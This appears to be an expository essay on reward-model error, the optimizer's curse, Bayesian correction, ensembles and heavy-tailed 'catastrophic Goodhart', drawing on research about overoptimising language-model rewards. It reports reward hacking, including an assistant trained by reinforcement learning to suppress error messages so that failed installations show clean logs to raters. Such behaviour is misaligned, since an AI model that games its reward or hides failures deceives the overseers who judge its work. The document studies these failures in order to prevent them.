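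The researchers warn that this may not carry over to human labels. Their students had not previously been trained to imitate weak models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The students also did relatively poorly at reward modelling, recovering about 30–40% of the gap between weak and strong supervision, and only with extra training on the answers and early stopping that used the correct labels. Besides, students that depart from the labels have either stopped short of the best fit or generalised beyond the data. With unlimited data on the same answers, squared loss would still penalise every departure from the average rating.

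### Information that never reaches the model

*Hidden information* is any fact that affects an answer's true value but does not appear in the model's input. A reward model that scores medical advice can't account for a user's allergy unless the conversation mentions it. At best, it can score each answer at its average value for the users who might have asked the question. Such a score is calibrated, so the result is regret rather than disappointment, meaning that a different answer would have suited this particular user better.

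Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the broader term *hidden context* for anything that influences raters but is missing from the model's input, including who the rater is. They show that a model trained on numerical ratings still learns the average value, as in the medical case, but that one trained on comparisons can learn something else. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot, most of whose users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students.

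Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value by reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. The average gain is 3.2 units, so a model fitted to accurate ratings would score an answer higher for including the information. But a model trained on comparisons would score that answer lower, because 80% of comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparison training ranks answers by *Borda count*, the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives, which can give too little weight to strong preferences.

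They also prove that when comparisons depend on hidden context, no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average value, even from unlimited comparisons. The ranking is correct if hidden context adds independent noise to each answer's value, drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Otherwise, training on comparisons can turn hidden information into a systematic error in the scores, and the model may no longer be calibrated.

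Raters can lack information too. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages, and a rater who sees only the log. In the paper's model, with unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns how good each log looks to the rater, given the rater's beliefs about what probably happened.

Suppose a clean log from the original assistant means a successful installation 90% of the time, and raters know this. If the score depends only on the log, best-of-n leaves that rate unchanged, so a winner with a clean log still succeeds 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning can lower the rate by teaching the assistant to suppress errors after failed installations. The score for a clean log stays the same, so disappointment returns. Lang and colleagues note that the discrepancy would vanish if raters knew the assistant's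 exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but they consider this unrealistic. Hidden information therefore leads to disappointment when optimisation changes how the hidden facts relate to the visible ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single score, which gives a rough measure of hidden context. They estimated the share of the variation in value that the visible text explains. When raters judged only helpfulness, the share was 0.89 with one version of the method and 0.63 with another. When they mixed in comparisons that raters had judged by harmlessness, without telling the model which were which, the shares fell to 0.53 and 0.41.

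The wide gap between the two versions makes the absolute figures unreliable, but both fell when the researchers hid the labelling objective. The remainder also includes raters' momentary slips, which count as hidden context under this definition but don't affect an answer's true value, so it may overstate the amount of hidden information that causes regret.

### How often raters disagree

Agreement rates don't directly measure labelling error, because raters who share a bias can agree on the wrong label. Disagreement can come from random mistakes, which average out, or from differences in taste and interpretation, which may not.

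| Source | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *TaP* (2025) | Different people on the same pair | Nearly 80% agreement |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences* | Three to five people on the same pair | Conflicting preferences on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in another |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) | The same people three days later | 68.0% agreement |
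| Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* | The same person on similar items | Ratings at least 15 points apart (out of 100) on 20% of pairs in one dataset and 36% in another |

The 68.0% figure comes from only 75 comparisons by ten people, but it shows why disagreement is hard to interpret. If everyone had an 80% chance of choosing one particular answer in each pair, independently each time, the expected self-agreement would be 0.8² + 0.2², which is also 68%. Then there might be no systematic error, and more ratings would show which answer each person tended to prefer.

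Zhang and colleagues found that random mistakes explain only a minority of the disagreement between people, with more than 75% of disagreements involving factors such as an answer's length, its complexity or an ambiguous request. Raters with representative tastes can still reveal V if it means the average value to all users. But if V means the value to the person who asked, that person's tastes are hidden information.

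Some ratings may not reflect any preference. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safeguards. The researchers argue that this noise has a direction, in reply to the objection that a richer statistical model of rater noise could absorb such inconsistencies. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement for 18.6% of prompts.

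This shows that the average rating depends on which raters are included, but not that the consistent raters are closer to the truth. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look consistent because the scale leaves little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

Model size seems to make little difference when people disagree in this way. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), scores from a one-billion-parameter Llama model had a rank correlation of 0.417 with human ratings on 500 pairs, compared with 0.428 for a 70-billion-parameter one. On the 60% of pairs where people disagreed most, the correlations fell to 0.229 and 0.261. These were general language models, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about reward models trained on such ratings.

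### Four reward models with the same raters

An invented example shows how the floor interacts with capacity and data. Let V have variance 1, and let a reward model's score be U = f + e + b, where f is the part of V that the model captures, e is estimation error, and b is labelling error with variance 0.1. These three parts and the part of V that the model misses are all normal and independent. The visible text determines at most 0.9 of the variance of V, and the other 0.1 depends on hidden information.

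Let f, e and b be the variances of the three parts of the score. Only the part with variance f is related to the true value. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average true value of 3.24 × f/√(f + e + b). On average, its true value falls short of its score by a fraction (e + b)/(f + e + b) of that score.

| Reward model | f | e | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Share missing | Regret |
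|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.90 | 2.17 | 25% | 1.07 |
| Large, same data | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.83 | 2.46 | 36% | 0.78 |
| Large, much more data | 0.9 | 0.01 | 3.26 | 2.90 | 11% | 0.34 |
| Large, unlimited data | 0.9 | 0 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Perfect selector | 1 | 0 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0% | 0 |

On the same data, the large model picks better answers than the small one but overstates their value by more. A developer who checked only how much the scores overstated the winners' value would wrongly conclude that the larger model was worse. More data removes most of the regret, but going from much more data to unlimited data adds less than 0.02 to the winner's value.

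Hidden information and rater bias would each leave the winner worth about the same, but only bias would make its score too high. If raters had no bias but the information stayed hidden, the winner would be worth 3.07, equal to its score. If nothing were hidden but the bias remained, the winner would be worth 3.09, which is 9% less than its score.

The example assumes that both models learn the full labelling error, which is reasonable for a simple bias such as a preference for long answers. A small model might be unable to learn a subtler bias, and extra capacity would then increase b as well as f. The error floor doesn't make stronger selection harmful in this example. With a million candidates, the model with unlimited data would pick an answer worth 4.37 on average, compared with 4.86 for the best one.

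### Lowering the floor

The floor depends on the ratings and the inputs, and developers can change both. In the example with unlimited data, halving the variance of the labelling error raises the winner's value from 2.92 to 2.99 and cuts the missing share to 5%. Adding inputs that reveal half of the hidden part raises the value to 3.00 but leaves the missing share near 10%.

Zhang and colleagues found that verbosity played a part in 38% of the disagreements they analysed in one dataset and 44% in the other. A reward model could settle some of these cases if its input included whether the user wanted a short answer.

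Clearer instructions can improve the ratings. *Omni-Reward* (2025) gave raters an explicit written criterion for each comparison and reported an agreement score of 0.701, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That score excludes 23% of samples, discarded because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15%, discarded because raters could not agree. Part of the high agreement therefore comes from leaving out hard cases, which a deployed reward model would still have to score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that verified preferences and clear protocols substantially improved reward models on every benchmark it used, but concluded that some preferences remain ill-defined even under a structured protocol.

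When raters see only part of what happened, Lang and colleagues propose modelling what the raters saw and believed. If the developer knows both, the raters' comparisons sometimes determine the true values up to a constant. In other cases, enough ambiguity remains to allow arbitrarily high regret. Showing raters more of the assistant's work would address the problem more directly, though people have limited time to check it.

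A developer can also restrict what the reward model can learn from raters. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the reward is a weighted combination of items in a written rubric. The researchers fitted it to the preferences of Gemma, a language model following written principles. The fitted reward gave sycophancy a positive weight even though the principles discouraged it, so replacing human raters with a model did not remove the bias. The researchers then required the weights on undesirable behaviours to be zero or less. Using a rubric also makes it harder for the reward model to learn biases that depend on information outside the rubric.

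This is a case for *less* capacity. In the example with unlimited data, a restriction that eliminated the labelling error would improve the result as long as f stayed above 0.81. At f = 0.85, the winner would be worth 2.99 instead of 2.92, and its true value would equal its score. It is hard to find a restriction that excludes the bias without also excluding much of the true goal.

Developers can instead target known biases with extra training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the artificially exaggerated answer always lost. This reduced how often the models disagreed with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5%, while roughly maintaining their performance on a standard benchmark. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated features, such as length and agreement with the user, and that penalising only one redirects optimisation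 towards the rest.

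## The case for correcting the estimates instead

All of these measures try to make the proxy more accurate. Another approach is to accept the error and adjust each score for it before choosing. The best-known version comes from decision analysis, a field that helps organisations choose between options such as rival investments. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that choosing the highest estimate can lead to substantial disappointment. They proposed adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism".

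*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof of the curse. Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the true values of n options and U₁, …, Uₙ their estimates. The estimates are unbiased, so each one equals the true value on average. Option k has the highest estimate and option m has the highest true value. Then

Vₖ − Uₖ ≤ Vₖ − Uₘ ≤ Vₘ − Uₘ.

The first inequality holds because Uₖ is at least Uₘ, and the second because Vₘ is at least Vₖ. The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates do not affect which option is best. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or less, and its average is negative if there is any chance of choosing the wrong option. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the errors.

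If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raised the figure for values one unit apart from 0.22 to 0.54. With values two units apart, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

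### Choosing by posterior means

A Bayesian starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution for the true values before seeing any estimates. Combining it with a description of how noisy the estimates are gives a *posterior* distribution. Let U stand for all n estimates together, and let Mᵢ = E[Vᵢ | U] be the posterior mean of option i. Choose the option k with the highest posterior mean. Given U, both k and Mₖ are fixed, so

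E[Vₖ − Mₖ] = E[E[Vₖ | U] − Mₖ] = E[Mₖ − Mₖ] = 0.

Expected disappointment is zero for any number of options. The same step shows that no other rule using the same estimates achieves a higher expected value. If another rule picks option j, then E[Vₖ] − E[Vⱼ] = E[Mₖ − Mⱼ], which cannot be negative. Average regret is therefore as low as possible with these estimates, though it is rarely zero.

The original estimates and the posterior means are unbiased in different senses. The original estimates are right on average among options with the same true value, while the posterior means are right on average among options with the same posterior mean. Someone choosing among the options knows the estimates but not the true values, so only the second property prevents disappointment. In the Gaussian model, the correction turns classical error into Berkson error.

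### When the correction changes the choice

If the scout's ratings are all equally noisy, halving them leaves the same player on top. Correcting the estimates also leaves the top choice unchanged whenever expected value rises with the score, which happens with normal noise of equal variance but not with every kind of noise.

*Robust Delegation*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an exception in which a Bayesian prefers the option with the lower score. True values have variance 1, and the noise is equally likely to add or subtract 10. A score of 11 almost certainly means a true value of 1, while a score of −7 almost certainly means a true value of 3. Among 1,000 such options, the highest raw score belongs to the best of the roughly 500 that gained 10 points, and its true value averages about 3.04. Choosing by posterior means raises that average to nearly 3.24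 and removes almost all of the disappointment, which was 10 when choosing by raw score.

Unequal noise can also change the ranking. Suppose that ability again has mean 0 and variance 1. A careful scout whose error has variance 0.25 rates player A at 2.4, and a careless scout whose error has variance 1 rates player B at 3.0. The posterior means are

A: 2.4 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 1.92

B: 3.0 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1.50.

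The team should sign A, who has about a 69% chance of being the better player.

Correcting the estimates can help a lot when there are many candidates. Suppose the careful scout rates 500 players, and a much worse scout, whose error has variance 4, rates another 500. The player with the highest raw rating almost always comes from the worse scout's list and has an average ability of about 1.36. The player with the highest posterior mean almost always comes from the careful scout's list and has an average ability of about 2.72. Choosing by posterior mean therefore doubles the chosen player's average ability and cuts regret from 1.88 to 0.52, using the same ratings.

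### Where the prior comes from

Several readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an essay recommending Smith and Winkler's remedy, asked which prior to use and whether the correction ever changes a decision. One replied with a puzzle about ten boxes of gold coins. Each box is labeled with an estimate, which is the true number of coins plus the difference between two dice rolls. The first box is labeled 50 and its dice had one side each, so the estimate is exact. The other nine had 20-sided dice and are labeled 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54.

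The reader advised taking the 50, and then revealed that the other nine boxes held 45 coins each. Without that knowledge, the box marked 60 would be the better choice if the standard deviation of the true numbers were more than about three coins.

The estimates give some evidence of how much the true numbers vary. The nine high-noise estimates have a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5, so the true numbers seem to have a variance of only about 5. A linear correction then keeps about 7% of each estimate's distance from the group average of 48.6, which lowers the 60 to 49.4, just below the certain 50. The variance estimate is rough because it uses only nine boxes, but 1,000 boxes would give a good one.

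Statisticians call a model of this kind *hierarchical* because it estimates the prior itself from the data. Smith and Winkler's paper uses one. A paper on decision trees published a year later also used one, according to a co-author's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), which reports that the paper has had only three citations in 20 years.

From a sample of 1,000 ratings, the scout can estimate the total variance, 1 + s², to within about 4 or 5%. If he also knows that s² = 1, he can estimate the correct multiplier of 0.5 to within about 0.02. The resulting error in the winner's expected value is about 0.1, compared with a disappointment of 2.29 without any correction. But he cannot tell from the ratings alone how much of the total variance is noise. A developer needs fresh ratings from people to measure that, since a reward model normally gives the same response the same score each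 time.

A second set of ratings can also replace the prior. If the first set determines the choice and the second, which must be independent and unbiased, estimates the value of what was chosen, average disappointment is zero. Suppose each of 1,000 players has two independent ratings with s² = 1. Choosing by the first rating gives a player worth 2.29 on average, and his second rating also averages 2.29. Choosing by the mean of the two ratings gives a player worth 2.65 on average, but that mean is 3.97 on average. The team can either give up 0.36 of ability for an unbiased estimate or choose by both ratings and correct the result with a prior.

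A developer can avoid most of this trade-off by collecting second ratings only for winning answers. With the same noise levels, second ratings of 100 winners from separate best-of-1,000 choices would measure the average shortfall to within about an eighth of a unit. However, they would not reveal a bias that the raters share with the reward model's training data.

A second set of estimates is also useful in reinforcement learning. In Q-learning, a program estimates the value of each action partly from the highest estimated value among the actions available next, so it repeatedly selects overestimates. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes Hado van Hasselt's Double Q-learning, which uses one set of estimates to pick the action and another to value it. In related work on choosing between models, van Hasselt found that some ways of splitting the data produce underestimates,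 and that no single method is best in every case.

### Does Bayes beat Goodhart?

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, took up Smith and Winkler's remedy. *Robust Delegation* is part of *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), a series about agents smaller than the world they reason about. It says regressional Goodhart is apparently the easiest form to beat, because one can "just use Bayes!" Demski (2019) withdrew this claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, which says that Bayes' rule does not fully beat even the regressional kind. The current text of MIRI's essay keeps the slogan but adds that posterior means are often too hard to compute, and that people should trust them only if one of the hypotheses under consideration is true, a condition called *realizability*.

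Demski does not dispute the proof, which shows that a Bayesian never expects to be disappointed *by his own prior*. If the prior is wrong, an observer may still be able to predict the disappointment. Let M′ be the posterior mean under the prior someone uses, and M the posterior mean under the correct one. If k is the option with the highest M′, then

expected disappointment = E[M′ₖ − Vₖ] = E[M′ₖ − Mₖ].

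The corrected estimate M′ is itself a proxy for M, and choosing the highest M′ favours options for which M′ is too high. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the adjustment only produces new estimates with the same problem. The objection can be right only when the prior is wrong. Putting a prior on the choice of prior may help, but the result can still be wrong in the same way.

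The table shows what happens if a team uses the wrong variance for ability, when the true variance is 1. The middle columns describe the highest-rated of 1,000 players at s² = 1, and the last column is for players A and B from earlier.

| Assumed variance of ability | Winner's corrected rating | Winner's true value | Disappointment | Choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.92 | 2.29 | −1.37 | A |
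| 1 (correct) | 2.29 | 2.29 | 0 | A |
| 4 | 3.67 | 2.29 | 1.37 | B |
| No correction | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | B |

The correction is too small if the prior is too wide, and too large if the prior is too narrow. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that priors will more often be too wide, because people who don't know the true values tend to choose wide ones. A correction with the wrong prior can still be much better than none. For example, a correction that assumes a variance of 4 removes 40% of the disappointment.

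A failure of realizability is harder to repair. In the earlier example, answers improve with length up to a point and then get worse. If a Bayesian considers only straight lines, the posterior concentrates on the best straight line as data accumulate, and that line's prediction for the longest of 1,000 answers is too high by about 2.4. More data reduce the Bayesian's stated uncertainty but not this error.

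Demski therefore also asks for calibration, meaning that someone who has seen many estimates turn out too high should stop accepting estimates of that kind. Some learning methods are guaranteed to become calibrated eventually, even without realizability, and Demski thinks this addresses much of the regressional problem. But these methods learn from experience, so they offer little assurance about extreme scores that are rare in their training data.

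Demski also doubts that assigning probability to several possible goals protects the true one. Suppose the true goal has a probability of 0.3, and outcomes score from 0 to 1 on every goal. An outcome that scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on all the others has an expected value of 0.7, so it beats a compromise that scores 0.65 on every goal. The true goal is guaranteed some influence on the choice only if its probability is above one half.

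Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal Demski was criticising, replied that the one-half figure assumes the true goal is roughly linear in resources. If losing an essential ingredient causes a steep loss, an optimiser that knows this will avoid sacrificing that ingredient completely. He also argued that realizability holds by construction if the correct preferences are defined as the output of a specified process. Demski agreed that such information helps, but was unsure that it fully solves the problem. Armstrong's second argument makes the true goal realizable by redefining it, so the process's output may still differ from what people want.

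Someone who cannot trust the prior can also select less aggressively. *Robust Delegation* describes a *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution of options. If the average overestimate across the whole distribution is at most c, the average overestimate within the top fraction is at most c/f, because at worst all the overestimation falls there. With c = 0.01 and f = 1%, the bound is 1. Demski likes that greater certainty about the goal permits a smaller f, and thus more aggressive selection. The method still needs a trustworthy distribution and an estimate of c.

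### A preference for simple functions

A common remedy for overfitting is a prior that favours simple functions. Under *minimum message length*, for example, the developer picks the function that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. The optimizer's curse also comes from noise, but whether the prior remedies it too depends on how the developer uses the prior.

Keeping only the most probable function can leave the optimizer's curse in place. Suppose that, after seeing the data, a straight line has probability 0.6 and a curve has probability 0.4. The line gives a very long answer a value of 3, and the curve gives it −2. Both give a shorter answer a value of 1.5. A developer who keeps only the line picks the long answer and expects 3, but its average value is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1, which is less than the shorter answer's 1.5. The overestimate comes from ignoring the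 curve, not from overfitting, since the line is both the simpler function and the more probable one.

A developer who averages the predictions of both functions, weighted by their probabilities, picks the shorter answer and has no expected disappointment, provided the probabilities are right. So a simplicity prior can remove the curse if the developer chooses by posterior means. In some models, using only the most probable function gives the same result. For example, in a linear model with normal noise and a normal prior on the weights, that function predicts the posterior mean of every answer, so it is enough to penalize large weights by exactly the right amount. This isn't guaranteed for large neural networks, and developers usually choose their penalties to improve average accuracy, not the accuracy of the highest scores.

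### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Computing a posterior over all the functions a large network can represent is not feasible. As a rough substitute, developers have trained several reward models from different random starting points and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. The final score can be the average across the ensemble, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

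The last two kinds of score are *pessimistic*. They differ from posterior means because shrinkage lowers above-average ratings and raises below-average ones, while a penalty lowers both. If the team subtracts λ standard deviations of error from each rating, it will prefer A to B only if λ is above 1.2. The right λ depends on the candidates. If λ is too large, the chosen candidates will tend to turn out better than their scores, but the team may pass over better ones.

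Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a *gold reward model*, a large fixed model that stands in for the true goal, to label the training data and measure V. They looked for *overoptimisation*, where the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls. With best-of-n, pessimistic scores practically eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%, both with clean labels and with 25% label noise. With reinforcement learning, pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty on KL divergence prevented it. But the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the true goal, so the experiment contained no systematic labelling error.

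Ensembles cannot detect errors that all their members share. Suppose each reward model's error has a shared part and an individual part, both with variance 0.5. Averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 1 to 0.6, and the value of the top-scoring answer among 1,000 rises from 2.29 to 2.56. Its score still exceeds its value by 1.54. A developer who estimates the error from disagreement among the models will measure only the individual part, which contributes 0.1 to the variance of the average. A correction based on that figure removes only a sixth of the gap between score and value.

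Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) similarly found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining generalised better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training, and both did better than single models. Some failures persisted because every member made similar mistakes.

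Later work has also built pessimism into the selection procedure. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) proves that best-of-n suffers from reward hacking when n is large. It proposes a pessimistic alternative whose performance, under its assumptions, does not degrade as the number of samples grows.

### Whether a larger model supplies the calibration

With unlimited capacity and unlimited unbiased ratings, a model's score for an answer is a posterior mean and needs no further correction. Increasing capacity and correcting the estimates then lead to the same scores. With limited data, however, a larger model may need more correction than a smaller one.

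A developer can calibrate the scores overall without a larger model by collecting fresh ratings and working out the average true value at each score. But this uses only the score, so it misses much of what a full correction can achieve. In the example with 500 players per scout, a manager who did not know which scout had produced each rating could still learn that a rating of 6.8 means an ability of about 1.36. That would correct his expectations of the player he signs, but he would need to know which ratings are unreliable to choose a better player, with an expected ability of 2.72.

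A larger reward model may learn this from an answer's text, for example by recognising a subject on which it has little training data. The 2023 theorem gives some support for this, since it shows that minimising loss in large networks can produce *multicalibration*. This means calibration within every group of inputs that a network of a given size can pick out, and larger networks can pick out more groups.

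Rare groups are hard to correct because training gives them little weight. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in a million by 10 units. Correcting the mistake would reduce the average squared error by only 0.0001. In a choice among 1,000 answers, an overrated answer would be present about once in 1,000 attempts. With a million answers, the chance rises to 63%, and if one is present, it would almost certainly be chosen.

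## The case that the shape of the error matters more than its size

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) keeps the equation U = V + X, with the error X independent of the true goal V, but drops the assumption that both are normally distributed. The outcome of hard selection then depends mainly on how common extreme errors are, so a proxy with a small average error can do worse than one with a much larger average error.

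They model selection as keeping every option that scores at least t, then raising t. Best-of-n behaves similarly, because the winning score tends to rise with the number of candidates. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0, and *light-tailed* otherwise. Heights are light-tailed, while stock-market returns are a standard heavy-tailed example.

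### Two ways to reach a high score

Suppose the true value V and the error X are independent standard normal variables, and an option's score, V + X, is 6. The probability density of a pair (v, x) is proportional to exp(−(v² + x²)/2). The exponent is −9 for an even split of 3 and 3, and −18 if one source contributes all 6, so the even split is e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely. A very high score usually comes from both value and error, so selecting for higher scores keeps raising V.

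If both densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, a score of 16 is about five times as likely to come entirely from one source (exponent −4) as from an even split (exponent −2√8, or about −5.7). The highest-scoring options then get almost all of their score from value or almost all of it from error, with even odds. If extreme errors are even slightly more likely than extreme values, the odds shift towards error as t rises, and in the limit selection raises only X. For tails of the form exp(−x^c), Thomas and Kwa place the change from a score split between both sources to one dominated by a single source at c = 1.

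### The exact conditions

The version of the result in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, has three conditions besides independence:

- V has a finite average.
- X is *subexponential*: if X₁ and X₂ are two independent copies of X, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. In other words, when the sum of two errors is huge, it is almost always because one of them is.
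- For some p > 1, tᵖ·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0. The tail of V must be lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] approaches E[V], the average over all options, so in the limit, selecting for high U does no better on average than choosing at random. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

The proof, which first appeared in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), divides the possible values of V into four ranges. Very low values are rare and would need an even larger error to reach t. For ordinary values, the error's tail is so flat that a slightly higher V hardly improves the chance of reaching t, so selection leaves their distribution almost unchanged. In the third range, V and the error X are both moderately large, which is unlikely when tails are heavy. In the fourth, V is large enough to reach t with almost no error, which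 is much rarer than an error large enough to reach t with an ordinary V.

The favourable theorem requires P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) to approach 0 as t grows, as it does for normal or bounded error. If V has a finite average and no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] then grows without bound, whatever the tail of V. For any target c, an option with V below c needs an error above t − c to be selected, while an option with V above c + 1 needs an error of at most t − c − 1. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare relative to the smaller one, so the second group eventually makes up nearly all of the selected options.

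Exponential error falls between the two theorems because the ratio P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) is constant. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out a case in which V is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once t passes 1, the average value of the selected options stays constant, at about 0.90 if the average error is 0.1.

Independent error can make selection useless, but not harmful on average. For any fixed error x, the condition U ≥ t becomes V ≥ t − x, and selecting on that cannot lower the average of V.

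### A small error with a heavy tail

Suppose the value V is standard normal and the error X is one tenth of a variable with Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The t distribution looks like a bell curve, but the probability of exceeding x falls only as 1/x³ for large x. The error's variance is 0.03 and the correlation between score and value is 0.985, so the proxy is excellent by the usual measures.

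The chance that X alone exceeds 5 is about 9 in a million, compared with 0.3 in a million for V alone. The table compares this proxy, which has Student error (second column), with one that has normal error of the same variance.

| Score at least | Share of options | Average true value, Student error | Average true value, normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 620 | 3.08 | 3.19 |
| 3.5 | 1 in 3,000 | 3.25 | 3.65 |
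| 4 | 1 in 14,000 | 2.80 | 4.11 |
| 5 | 1 in 80,000 | 0.91 | 5.04 |
| 6 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.58 | 5.98 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.31 | 9.81 |

The two proxies are nearly interchangeable up to a score of about 3, but beyond 3.5, selecting harder on the heavy-tailed one makes the result worse. When best-of-n uses the heavy-tailed proxy, the winner's true value averages a little over 3 among 1,000 candidates, about 1.3 among 100,000 and about 0.4 among a million. If the error were normal with the same variance, the winner among a million would average 4.79. Even the careless scout, whose normal error has a variance of 1, would average 3.44 when choosing from a million players.

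Choosing by posterior mean would avoid most of this loss. An option that scores 4 has an expected value of about 3.4 and one that scores 10 has an expected value of about 0.4, so the correction would reverse their order. A cruder remedy is to cap the score at 3.5 and choose at random among the options that reach the cap, which gives an average true value of 3.25. Both remedies require knowing roughly the score above which high scores come mostly from error. Kwa and colleagues also warn that capping can misstate the goal when true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a trading program with capped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

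### What a more accurate model gains

Suppose a better model shrinks every error in the example to a tenth of its size. The tail of the error distribution still falls as 1/x³, so the theorem still applies. But the score that error alone is as likely to reach as value alone rises from 4.17 to 5.70. About one option in 66,000 has a value above 4.17, and about one in 170 million has a value above 5.70.

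That is a large gain for anyone using best-of-n, since few developers would generate 170 million answers to one question. The gain is less impressive in KL divergence, which rises from about 10 with 66,000 candidates to about 18 with 170 million. Reinforcement learning can reach the same divergence without generating all those answers.

At high enough thresholds, the size of the error stops affecting E[V | U ≥ t]. If V is standard normal and the error is independent of it, this expectation equals the density of U at t divided by P(U ≥ t), whatever the shape of the error. For large t, U has the same 1/t³ tail as the error, so the ratio approaches 3/t. Changing the scale of the error multiplies the density and the probability by the same factor, which cancels.

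The earlier bounds on disappointment and regret still apply, but they cover the case where the model improves while n stays fixed. The tail theorems cover increasing selection pressure on a fixed model. A developer who does both at once needs to know whether the model is improving faster than selection pressure is increasing.

More capacity could also change the shape of the error. For instance, the extreme errors might have a recognisable cause that a larger model can learn, although ordinary training gives such rare errors little weight.

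Combining several models can thin the tail more directly. If five models had independent errors like those in the example, averaging their scores would make an extreme error about 25 times rarer, but its probability would still fall as 1/x³. Taking the lowest of the five scores would thin the tail much more, because all five models would have to make an extreme error on the same answer, and the probability of that falls as 1/x¹⁵. Either method would help much less if the models shared their mistakes.

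### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning usually penalize KL divergence from the original model, hoping to keep the model close to answers on which the reward model is reliable. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail if the proxy scores are heavy-tailed. For any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy stays within the limit and exceeds the target on average.

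The construction leaves the original policy almost unchanged but very occasionally produces an answer with an enormous score. In the Student example, a policy that gives an answer scoring above 1,000 one time in 100 raises the average score by 15, because such answers average about 1,500. Its KL divergence is about 0.22. A policy that gives an answer scoring above 100,000 one time in 10,000 also raises the average by 15, but its KL divergence is only about 0.003. With standard normal scores, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

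Answers with very high scores are no better on average than other answers, so the average true value, V, hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues also show that if V is light-tailed, its average must return to that of the original policy as the KL divergence goes to zero. But when V and the error, X, are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high average V as the penalty is relaxed.

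The first result proves that bad policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both keep growing, which could allow V to rise too. They are more pessimistic about methods that hold the KL divergence near a fixed target. They argue that once the average score is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare errors more severe and letting the quality of its other answers decline.

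### The tails of two real reward models

Whether this applies to current systems depends on whether actual reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores for the Llama text. The larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

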